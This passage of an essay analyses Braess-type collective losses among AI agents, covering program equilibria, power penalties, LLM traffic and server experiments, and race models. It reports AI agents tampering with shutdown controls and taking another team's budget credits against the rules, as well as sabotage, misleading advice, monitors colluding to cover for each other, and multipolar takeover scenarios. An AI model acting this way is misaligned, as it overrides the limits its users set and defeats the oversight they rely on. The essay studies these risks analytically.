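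The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* traces it back through several earlier papers, the oldest from 1984. A version for the bridge would keep to an assigned old route if the other seventeen programs are identical to it, and otherwise cross. When all eighteen drivers submit this program, each pays 300. If one driver submits anything else, the others cross and she pays at least 360. No driver gains by submitting a different program, so restraint is an equilibrium. A causal theorist can accept this reasoning because each driver's choice of program affects what the others do.

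The identity test is brittle, because an extra space in one program would send everybody to the bridge. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what another program does rather than how it is written. One type searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of such a program cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. They used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The theorem says that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Each copy can prove that if a suitable proof exists, both will cooperate, so it can also prove that both will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of reasoning with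 a computer proof assistant.

Another type of program simulates its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program does in a simulation. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the chain ends. With more players, the chain branches. If each of eighteen drivers' programs simulates each of the other 17 with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 17(1 − ε) new ones on average. The expected total is finite only if this number is below 1, so ε must be above 16/17, or about 94 per cent. A program that stays off the bridge unconditionally that often would do little to deter others from crossing.

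All these designs also need the programs to finish running. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) either assumes that they do or assigns a default action, such as defecting, to any that don't. More importantly, the code that a program reads must be the code that its opponent will run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in two-player games, if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other can observe, the pure program equilibria have the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game, in which players choose actions directly. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The network shows why, since a driver would save at least 30 by secretly replacing her restrained program with one that crosses.

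Testing a program only partly substitutes for reading it. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can behave well on every test input and differently on all others, so testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real situation.

Even complete transparency doesn't guarantee restraint. A program that ignores its input and always crosses is a best response to seventeen others like it, so the bad equilibrium remains possible alongside the good one. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when successful strategies spread through a population. They consider this partly a danger, because transparency could also help AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work cover up for each other, at the expense of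 the people who rely on them.

### Agents built to dislike power

A seemingly simpler approach is to build agents that don't want power. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from a 2023 conference on multi-agent systems, takes a step in this direction, but it penalises the power that others have over an agent, not the agent's own power. It defines one agent's power over another as the most the first could reduce the second's payoff by changing its action for a single step. Each agent maximises its ordinary reward minus a weight λ times the power that others have over it.

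In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between an action with a payoff of 3, which an opponent can reduce to 0, and an action with a payoff of 2 whatever the opponent does. If λ is above 1/3, the agent chooses the guaranteed 2. The paper also describes agents trained in a cooking game, where two cooks can make nine soups if one of them uses a shared pot and eight if they keep to their private pots. The shared pot is faster, but either cook can ruin the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. With λ at 0.25, agents trained by the more successful of two methods gave up about a tenth of their task reward, and their power over each other fell by more than half.

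The method was not designed for Braess-type losses and would do little for the drivers. When all eighteen are on the bridge, each is already using both congestible roads, so no driver could raise anyone else's cost by changing route. By the paper's measure, no driver has any power over another, and the penalty is zero. A driver who went back to an old route would still lose 30 without reducing any penalty, so having everyone on the bridge remains an equilibrium however large λ is.

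The penalty is higher at the even split than in the jam. At the even split, each of the nine drivers on the other route could add 10 to a driver's cost by joining her congestible road. If she alone crosses, each of the other seventeen could add 10. The paper averages over the other agents, so crossing raises their power over her from about 5.3 to 10. λ would have to be more than 23 for this increase to outweigh the 110 she saves by crossing, and even then it would deter her only while the others didn't cross.

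Penalising an agent's own power would work better here. The paper mentions earlier research by Turner and others on this idea for single agents. Suppose that crossing carries a penalty, like a toll, which each driver dislikes as much as an equal increase in her journey. If the penalty is above 110, nobody crosses and everyone has a journey of 300. If it is 60, there is an equilibrium in which ten drivers cross and have journeys of 280, while the other eight have journeys of 350, for an average of about 311. If it is below 30, everyone still crosses.

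But all the drivers would have to be built this way. If seventeen ordinary drivers cross and one driver has a penalty above 110, she stays on an old route and ends up with 390, the worst of the four outcomes. Her designer could reduce that by 30 a trip by removing the penalty. If the other seventeen also had the penalty, removing hers would reduce her total by 110.

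## Do AI agents take options that hurt the whole group?

The reasoning about the bridge assumes that each driver takes the route that is best for her. AI agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may not choose what is best for themselves. Researchers have recently begun to test groups of these agents in games where individual and group interests conflict.

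Such a group can do badly for different reasons. The agents may be following their own incentives, in which case none of them could do better by changing course alone. They may be failing to coordinate, so that some could do better by changing course but don't. Or they may be seeking power, by trying to gain options or control that their task did not give them. A Braess-type loss requires only that agents follow their incentives. The experiments include clear examples of the first two causes, but much less evidence of power-seeking.

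### Eighteen AI drivers

Goodyear and colleagues repeated the 18-driver experiment with 18 copies of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They adapted the instructions Rapoport and colleagues had written for people, which told each player to maximise its own payoff of 400 points minus its travel cost. The agents played 40 rounds with the bridge and, in separate runs, 40 without it.

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the researchers had to describe the earlier rounds each time they asked an agent for a decision. They compared eight descriptions, which differed in three ways. An agent received either a full transcript of its earlier exchanges or a summary, saw either its payoffs or its regrets, and saw either everyone's routes or only its own. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned on the best route, given everyone else's choices. The table shows how many of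 the 18 agents took the bridge in an average round.

| What the agent saw | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs and its own routes | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regrets and everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regrets and its own routes | 17.52 | 17.71 |

In equilibrium all 18 drivers take the bridge. Among human players, an average of 14.82 took it. Two standard learning algorithms, which gradually favour routes that have worked well, averaged 13.81 and 13.87. The AI agents ranged from far below these figures to almost exactly 18. They used the bridge more when they were given summaries, regrets or less information about other drivers.

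Regret, like unilateral value, holds the other drivers' choices fixed. A driver on the bridge always has a regret of zero, and a driver on an old route always has a regret of at least 30, even though everyone would be better off if fewer drivers crossed. This explains why the agents that saw summaries of their own routes and regrets took the bridge and paid about 358 per trip on average.

The group's total cost is lowest with two to four drivers on the bridge, but the average of 4.74 there more likely reflects poor play than restraint. The researchers read the agents' explanations informally and report that agents with full transcripts often considered only the latest round, and that agents who saw everyone's routes sometimes followed the crowd. The runs without the bridge support this explanation, because an average of only about 15 per cent of the agents with transcripts were on the less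 crowded route, compared with about 40 per cent of those with summaries and 50 per cent in equilibrium. Under the network's cost functions, these shares imply average costs of at least 344 with transcripts and 304 with summaries.

So the agents with summaries could lose nearly the full 60 when the bridge opened, while those with transcripts were already losing much of it through poor coordination. Identical agents must make different choices to split evenly, but they can all take the bridge without coordinating.

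The experiment is good evidence that AI agents can follow their individual incentives into a Braess-type loss. It is not evidence of power-seeking, because the researchers listed the bridge among the available routes. No agent had to work to gain access to it, and none could keep the others off. The results come from a single model, and Goodyear and colleagues suggest repeating the test with models that reason at length before they answer.

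### A warning that fills one road

Later experiments used newer models in different games. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied a choice between two identical roads. If *n* of *N* commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose a road in each of 60 rounds. Each agent was given its own recent travel times, and the researchers varied the message sent to all agents before they chose.

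With no message, almost every agent changed roads every round, so the crowd moved back and forth and trips averaged 96 minutes. Reporting the previous day's travel times reduced the average to 71 minutes, and naming the road that had been less crowded reduced it to 64. The researchers then added a warning to that tip that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to the recommended road. About 96 per cent of the agents now took the other road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. The pattern continued when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

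When 47 agents are on one road and three on the other, an agent that leaves the crowded road alone cuts its trip from 95 minutes to 26. On the bridge, by contrast, a driver who leaves alone loses 30 minutes. Yet in a typical round, only about 7 per cent of the agents changed roads. The crowded road is not an equilibrium, so the agents were failing to follow their own incentives as well as to coordinate. The researchers had added only a sentence, so the agents' options hadn't changed.

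Each agent seems to have expected the others to follow the tip, and so avoided the recommended road. But the others were copies of the same model and had read the same warning, so they avoided it too. In a sample of 2,750 explanations, 89 per cent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because every prompt asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react. Making the agents differ was the most effective remedy. In groups of 20, trips averaged 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the rest saw only travel times, compared with 71 when none received the warning and 95 when all did.

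Among people, trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. The experiment had twelve groups of 20 people, and half the groups received the warning. Some people consistently followed its advice and others consistently went against it, and these habits roughly balanced out. AI agents in groups of the same size averaged 96 minutes with the warning.

A further 240 people shared the roads with AI agents. With five agents among 20 commuters, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes. With fifteen agents, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the five people 44, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. People had no clear idea how many of their group were AI agents. Their average guesses were between 63 and 69 per cent, although the true share ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

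The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The warning lengthened trips by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, its average trip under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, stayed stuck on one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, whether or not the tip came with a warning. More reasoning can help or hurt, perhaps because an agent that thinks harder about what the others will do still reaches the same conclusion as its copies.

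### A server that everyone discovers at once

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) also studied a case in which a useful option becomes available to everyone. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, agents submitted jobs to two simulated servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as unavailable. Server A could now complete six jobs per round, and server B two. In the main test, nine agents each had one unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. The researchers showed them all a record of a successful request to server A.

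The nine agents could have completed eight jobs by splitting up between the two servers. Instead, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to A, and each group completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Nine agents that each independently chose A with a probability of about 74 per cent would have completed 7.40 jobs on average, more than any of the five models did.

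This too is a failure of coordination. Each agent was told to complete its own job, but if the other eight all choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. The agents had not been told how many others were waiting, which partly excuses their choice. But when the researchers told Haiku that nine agents remained, it still chose A every time. Giving Luna the same information reduced the crowding under one layout of the status report and increased it under another.

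The recovery of server A did not cause a Braess-type loss. With A out of service, at most two jobs could finish in a round, so the group gained even when everyone rushed to A. But shared knowledge of the recovery could hurt the group. When the researchers reduced A's capacity to three, Luna's groups completed an average of 4.71 jobs without the record of success and 3.75 with it. Server A was working in both cases, so the difference came from the information, not the option itself.

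Identical agents need some way to make different choices, such as the coin toss that would help identical drivers. In one test, each agent received a private random number without being told what it was for. Groups of Sol then completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6.00, and groups of Gemini completed 7.25 instead of 5.04. In a separate test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose it about two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, Sol completed only 5.12 jobs, because the whole group responded to it in the same way. Haiku ignored the numbers and Luna nearly did, so this remedy also depends on the model.

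### Selfish instructions in large groups

In the games with two roads and two servers, a group of perfectly self-interested agents would have done better than the AI agents did. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied games in which self-interest harms the group. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either selfish strategies or collective ones, which put the group's welfare first, and to turn them into code. Because the programs can play without the language models, the researchers could test groups of up to 256.

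In one of their games, the public goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of 64, a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 2/64, or about 0.03. As on the bridge, keeping the unit is best for the player in a single round whatever the others do, and almost all of the harm falls on other people. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 0.5, so the incentive to be selfish is weaker.

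The second game, a collective risk dilemma, rewards everyone if at least half the players contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. Each game lasts 20 rounds, so a strategy can depend on what the other players did in earlier rounds.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users choosing which model to use and whether to ask it for selfish or collective strategies. After every few games, each user compared results with another randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 repetitions. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0 per cent is the lowest possible total and 100 per cent is the highest.

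| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. The cause was individual incentive acting on the simulated users, who switched to strategies that had earned more for others. The AI models wrote the kind of strategy they were asked for, so the result does not show that language models become selfish on their own. The result also depends on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, although larger groups were at greater risk under every setting tested.

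The models also responded differently to the instruction to be selfish. Gemini's selfish strategies often contributed to the public good until the last round, and groups made up entirely of them still achieved good welfare. GPT's selfish strategies produced almost the worst possible result. Groups with only collective strategies didn't always do well. In the collective risk game, they contributed more than was needed, and in the shared resource game, groups of 64 collective Gemini strategies reached only about 50 per cent welfare. Those losses come from poor coordination, since every strategy in the group was supposed to serve the common good.

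The three games show that AI agents can reproduce the conflict behind Braess-type losses, and that the conflict gets worse as each agent bears a smaller share of the harm it does. They can't demonstrate a Braess-type loss itself, because none of them compares a group before and after it gains an option.

### Did the favoured agents win by taking the resource?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports a sharper contrast between individual and group outcomes. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a shared resource with limited capacity. When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated groups overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, while a favoured type of agent won 84.2 per cent of the time. The rules of the game suggest an explanation other than a few agents profiting from an overload they caused.

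An agent wins a point if it uses the resource when there is room or stays away when there is an overload. Otherwise it loses a point. There was room in only 8.5 per cent of rounds, so the favoured agents can have won by using the resource in at most 8.5 per cent of rounds. They won 84.2 per cent of rounds overall, so in at least 75.7 per cent of rounds they must have profited from the overload by staying away, rather than by taking the resource for themselves.

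An overload is not necessarily a loss for the group, either. If one of the seven agents uses the resource, that agent wins a point and the other six each lose one, totaling −5. If three try to use it, each of the three loses a point and each of the other four wins one, totaling +1. Frequent overloads might be a serious problem for a hospital network or a charging station, which are among Johnson's examples. But a Braess-type loss requires every agent's payoff to fall, and counting overloads doesn't measure that.

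Language-model reasoning also played little part in the agents' choices. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers set during training). Each model read recent demand figures and predicted the next digit. A separate program turned this prediction into an estimate of whether there would be room, and an adjustable setting made the agent more likely either to follow the estimate or to do the opposite. Agents set to do the opposite tend to use the resource when it is predicted to be crowded, so the overloads are partly a result of the game's rules.

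The title's claim about intelligence depends on a comparison with a much simpler group, which had fewer overloads when the resource was scarce. But Johnson gave each agent in that group a probability of trying to use the resource equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents. When seven agents share a resource with room for one, each tries one time in seven, which produces an overload in about 26 per cent of rounds. The simpler group's average demand therefore matches the capacity from the start, while the other agents have to approach that level without knowing the capacity or the size of the group.

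The ranking also reversed when at least four of the seven agents could use the resource, and the sophisticated groups had almost no overloads when there was room for five or more. Johnson cites separate research in which large commercial models did worse than small ones in the same game, but his own experiment doesn't compare them. It shows that correlated choices can overload a scarce resource, which is a coordination problem, but not that more intelligent agents are more prone to such overloads or that they seek power.

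### When agents can sabotage each other

Agents seeking power might try to restrict what others can do, just as a driver might try to keep others off the bridge. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models a chance to interfere with each other. Each model used energy to generate text and earned energy by answering exam questions. A model that ran out of energy became inactive unless another model donated some. The researchers told the models to maximise either their own energy or the group's total.

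In one version, a model could use 10 units of energy to make one of the available jobs worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only one of the five models did this, four times across all the runs, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy. The researchers conclude that the agents don't seem to prioritise destructive interference. But sabotage used up energy and brought no direct gain, since the agent responsible did not get the reward that others lost. Even a completely selfish agent had little reason to do it, so its rarity is weak evidence of restraint. A better test would let an agent benefit from shutting others out, as a driver with sole access to the bridge would.

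The agents' advice to one another was somewhat more suspicious. Before each round, every agent could recommend a job to each of the others. If several agents solved the same job, they split the reward. Agents with the selfish goal were more likely to recommend one job to several others while planning to avoid it themselves. Hansen and colleagues read this as a subtle sign of self-interest but note that such advice is not always irrational.

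These discussions also helped the agents coordinate. Without them, agents chose the same job 21.0 times per run instead of 12.8 under the selfish goal, and 21.4 times instead of 8.6 under the shared goal. Part of the increase occurred because agents saved energy by talking less, so more of them stayed active and looked for work.

A shared goal was not enough to make the group efficient. In the standard version, the three smallest models earned more energy than they spent when each pursued its own goal. When they pursued the group's total, they donated energy to revive the two larger models, which used a lot of energy and earned little. None of the five then earned as much as it spent.

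### How often do single agents reach for more?

The most direct evidence about power-seeking comes from tests of one agent at a time. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks that resemble ordinary computer work. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent could take credits from another team's budget to stop a service from slowing down, or tamper with the shutdown controls so that an analysis could finish before its machine shut down. The prompts did not suggest the shortcut, so the agents had to discover it in the files and tools available.

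The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took one in about 17 per cent of their trials. These figures combine resource-taking and resistance to shutdown with other shortcuts that, according to the researchers, may not strictly count as instrumental convergence, so they are not rates of power-seeking. The rules also permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions of each task. The reported differences between versions imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from these two.

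In the versions where the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 trials when the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when that procedure could not succeed. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it in about 8 per cent of trials if it helped with the task and in about 0.5 per cent if it didn't.

The agents mostly sought extra resources or control when these had a clear use. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, they had tried the official route first. This fits the idea that an agent takes an option for its unilateral value, but shows little sign of a general drive to accumulate options. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that the behaviour alone does not confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and they found no direct evidence that the agents were planning strategically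 against their users.

Agents also did not always break the rules when doing so was useful. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both faced a shortfall that the official procedure could not cover. GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and argued that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

No second agent was present to respond to that transfer. If every team had an agent willing to take credits from the others, the transfers alone would not change the total budget. They would leave every team worse off only if the agents also used up resources taking credits or defending against theft, or if the transfers interrupted work that all the teams relied on.

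## Does this make races among AI systems more worrying?

In a race, each agent gains by acquiring a capability first or faster, although all would prefer that none did. The capability might be computing power, control of a communication network or skill at breaking into other agents' systems. If instrumental convergence holds, AI systems with very different goals will find these capabilities useful. If each system that acquires one also harms the others, the bridge suggests that many systems could race to a result none of them wants.

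### A race among N agents

Suppose each of *N* agents can acquire a capability. Doing so gains the agent *g* and puts an expected loss of *h* on every other agent. If *k* of the others acquire it, an agent that joins them gets *g* − *kh*, and an agent that holds back gets −*kh*. The difference is *g*, whatever *k* is. If *g* is positive, acquiring the capability is therefore dominant, and all *N* agents do it. Each ends up with

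*g* − (*N* − 1)*h*,

which is worse than if nobody had acquired it whenever (*N* − 1)*h* is greater than *g*.

Here *g* is the unilateral value of the capability, and *g* − (*N* − 1)*h* is its equilibrium effect. Only the equilibrium effect depends on *N*, the number of agents. The table shows the results when *g* is 10 and *h* is 1.

| Agents | Gain from acquiring | Loss caused by the others | Result for each agent |
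|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 18 | 10 | 17 | −7 |
| 101 | 10 | 100 | −90 |

An agent has exactly the same reason to acquire the capability whether it is one of 101 or one of two, so testing one AI system on its own could not distinguish the two cases.

This race is worse than the one for the bridge. The first drivers to cross the bridge raise the group's total payoff, and further crossings lower it only when too many drivers follow. In the *N*-agent model, every acquisition changes the total by the same amount, *g* − (*N* − 1)*h*, so if the race is harmful at all, even the first acquisition lowers the total.

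The growing loss depends on *h* staying the same as the group gets larger. Suppose instead that each agent gains 10 by taking equal amounts from all the others. Then *h* is 10/(*N* − 1), and the transfers cancel out, so every agent ends at zero whatever the size of the group. Losses grow with *N* only if each new participant can harm all the others about as badly as it could harm a few. Malicious software that spreads to every connected system might do this, but a dispute over one data centre would not.

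### When an agent bears part of the harm

If an agent bears a share *b* of the total loss it causes to others, because it must pay damages or cares about those it harms, it acquires the capability only if *g* is greater than *b*(*N* − 1)*h*. With the same numbers, a share above 10/17, or about 59 per cent, is enough to deter each of 18 agents. With 101 agents, a share above 10 per cent is enough, because each acquisition does more harm in total.

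An agent that bears only the same loss as each of the others has a much weaker reason to hold back. If acquiring power lowers everyone's payoff by *h*, including its own, it goes ahead whenever its gain *g* is greater than *h*, and the size of the group no longer matters. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1, a million agents would still race, and each would end up with *g* − *Nh*, or −999,990.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision, so the players race even if it would destroy everyone and no gain could make up for it.

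A small change to the *N*-agent model shows how this can happen. Suppose the first acquisition causes an expected loss of *D* to everyone, and later ones add nothing. An agent that expects somebody else to go ahead loses *D* either way, so it does better by going ahead too and gaining *g*. But if it expects all the others to refrain, it gets *g* − *D* by going ahead and zero by refraining, so it refrains when *D* is greater than *g*. Everyone racing and everyone refraining are then both equilibria. A larger *D* strengthens the second equilibrium but does not remove the first.

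In other models, danger can do more to slow a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms keep racing perpetually when the risk is low, but high risk rules this out. A larger disaster gives an agent a stronger reason to slow down if doing so makes the disaster less likely, but not if it only lets a rival cause the same disaster.

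### Why losses on roads have a limit

In the 18-driver network, the total cost when everyone uses the bridge is 6,480, about 21 per cent above the lowest possible total of 5,360. Roughgarden and Tardos proved a general limit on such losses in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001). If the cost of each road rises linearly with traffic, and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic, the total cost in equilibrium is at most a third above the lowest possible total.

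Their proof starts from an equilibrium with a total travel time of *C* and halves the traffic on every road. If each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic, this is the fastest way overall to carry half the traffic, and the total travel time is at least *C*/4. From this halfway point, each added trip increases the total, including the delay to others, by at least the time one driver's trip takes in the full equilibrium. The second half of the traffic therefore adds at least *C*/2, whatever routes it takes. The total for all the traffic is then at least 3*C*/4 under any routing, so *C* is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

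This also limits Braess-type losses. After a new link opens, the drivers could still use their old routes, so the old total cannot be lower than the new optimum. The link can therefore raise the total by no more than a third. In the network that Carissimo and colleagues simulated, the cost per driver rises from 1.5 to 2, which reaches this limit. The limit is looser when each driver makes up a noticeable part of the traffic. For a finite number of drivers who all count equally, the total in the worst equilibrium with linear costs can be 2.5 times the optimum.

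The limit exists because, when travel time rises linearly with traffic, drivers bear a large part of the travel time they add. If a road takes each driver *ax* + *b* when *x* units of traffic use it, a little extra traffic delays the existing drivers by a total of *ax* per unit added. The new drivers spend *ax* + *b* themselves, so they bear at least half of the total.

That share is smaller when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos consider two roads, one with a fixed travel time of 1 and another with a travel time of *x*ᵖ, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it. Everyone takes the second road because it is never slower than the first, so the average travel time is 1. But each extra driver on the second road adds *p* times her own travel time to the other drivers' total. The table shows how much dividing the traffic better could reduce the average.

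| Steepness *p* | Average cost in equilibrium | Lowest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

As *p* grows, the lowest possible total travel time approaches zero, so the ratio can grow without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos proved a different kind of limit for such roads, again assuming that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. They showed that total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the lowest possible total for twice as much traffic. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a race for power.

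The one-third limit is little reassurance about AI systems, because an agent that breaks into other systems may suffer much less harm than it causes. In the basic *N*-agent model, it bears none of that harm, so the loss can keep growing as the group gets larger.

Roughgarden and Tardos also note that selfish routing would be optimal if each driver were charged for the delay she causes to others. Charging the eighteen drivers in this way would leave two, three or four of them on the bridge, the numbers that minimise the total. The equivalent for AI systems would be to make *b* equal to 1. Somebody would have to measure the harm and collect the payment, which may be impossible after a disaster.

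### Racing to win

Unlike road traffic, a race to build a powerful technology may have a finishing line. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

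Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. In equilibrium these effects balance, which gives

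*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if this is more than 1. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

This race produces a Braess-type loss. Suppose every team must at first choose full safety, then gains the option to cut corners. The table follows from the model's payoffs.

| Teams | Safety level chosen | Expected payoff with full safety | Expected payoff when free to cut corners |
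|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 18 | 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.003 |

Each team cuts corners to improve its chance of winning. Because all the teams do so equally, each team's chance stays at 1/*n*, and the only lasting change is a greater risk of disaster.

Less enmity makes the race safer. If *e* falls to 0.5, teams in a two-team race choose full safety, although a five-team race still has a 60 per cent chance of disaster. More information can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. With two teams, *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

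Extra teams usually make things worse, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When teams know only their own capabilities, only the weaker ones cut corners, and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that wins. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. In the *N*-agent model, however, another participant always makes things worse. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also shows a harm from adding competitors, because dividing an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

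A race is harder to stop than a Braess traffic jam because a race has a winner. Every driver in the jam would gain if the bridge closed to all. Before a race starts, each of two equally matched teams would also do better if both had to choose full safety, but a team that becomes confident of winning may prefer to carry on. Drivers can also close the bridge after a bad week, whereas a disaster caused by the winning AI might leave nobody able to learn from it. That would also remove the future rounds that make restraint worthwhile in a repeated game.

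Another difference is that a race can harm people who take no part in it. With five agents, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1, each agent in the *N*-agent model ends up 6 better off. If each acquisition also imposes a loss of 1 on each of a thousand people, the agents still gain 30 in total, but the people lose 5,000. The agents suffer no Braess-type loss, yet the outcome is far worse for people than if the agents had harmed only one another.

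### Harm without a single culprit

Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that competition could be fatal even if no single agent was to blame. In one of his several stories of human extinction from AI, automated companies trade more and more with each other until together they need nothing from companies outside their network.

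Critch calls the force behind such stories a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that hardly depends on which agents carry out which parts of it. Wars and economies are his more obvious examples. The *N*-agent model is a simple case, because any agent with a positive *g* would behave the same way in another's place. If a single agent dropped out, each of the others would gain only *h*.

In the *N*-agent model, shareholders can be harmed even if every company serves its own shareholders faithfully. Each company does what is best for its shareholders, given what the others do, and the harm comes from the other companies. A shareholder who understood this would still want her own company to continue as long as the others did. The possible objection that an automated company could be both faithful and as efficient as its rivals therefore doesn't rule out the harm, but it does reveal a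 gap in the stories. If the systems are faithful and capable, they could warn their owners of the result and help them agree to avoid it.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, agree that aligning each AI system with its own user is not enough when users' interests differ. They divide failures into three kinds:

- miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate
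- conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate
- collusion, when agents cooperate although people don't want them to

Hammond and colleagues define conflict to include any outcome that the agents could change to make at least one of them better off and none worse off. The eighteen drivers in the traffic jam are therefore in conflict, although nobody has threatened or attacked anyone. Hammond and colleagues give a similar everyday example, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would look full and nobody could rely on getting a table.

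AI might also weaken the barriers that now limit such behaviour. Few people would spend an evening phoning every restaurant, but an assistant could make the reservations in minutes. In the *N*-agent model, *g* is what remains after subtracting the effort of acquiring the capability. Reducing that effort can turn *g* from negative to positive for everybody at once, and so start a race even though the agents' goals have not changed.

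The usual argument from instrumental convergence is about a system that seeks power over humanity. Braess-type losses are a different reason for concern about AI, because the harm that Critch and Hammond and colleagues describe could arise among systems with quite modest aims. Their examples make the danger easier to imagine but don't show how likely it is. That depends on how much AI systems' actions harm others, and on whether the systems or their owners can stop the race.

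### Why rivals might hold back

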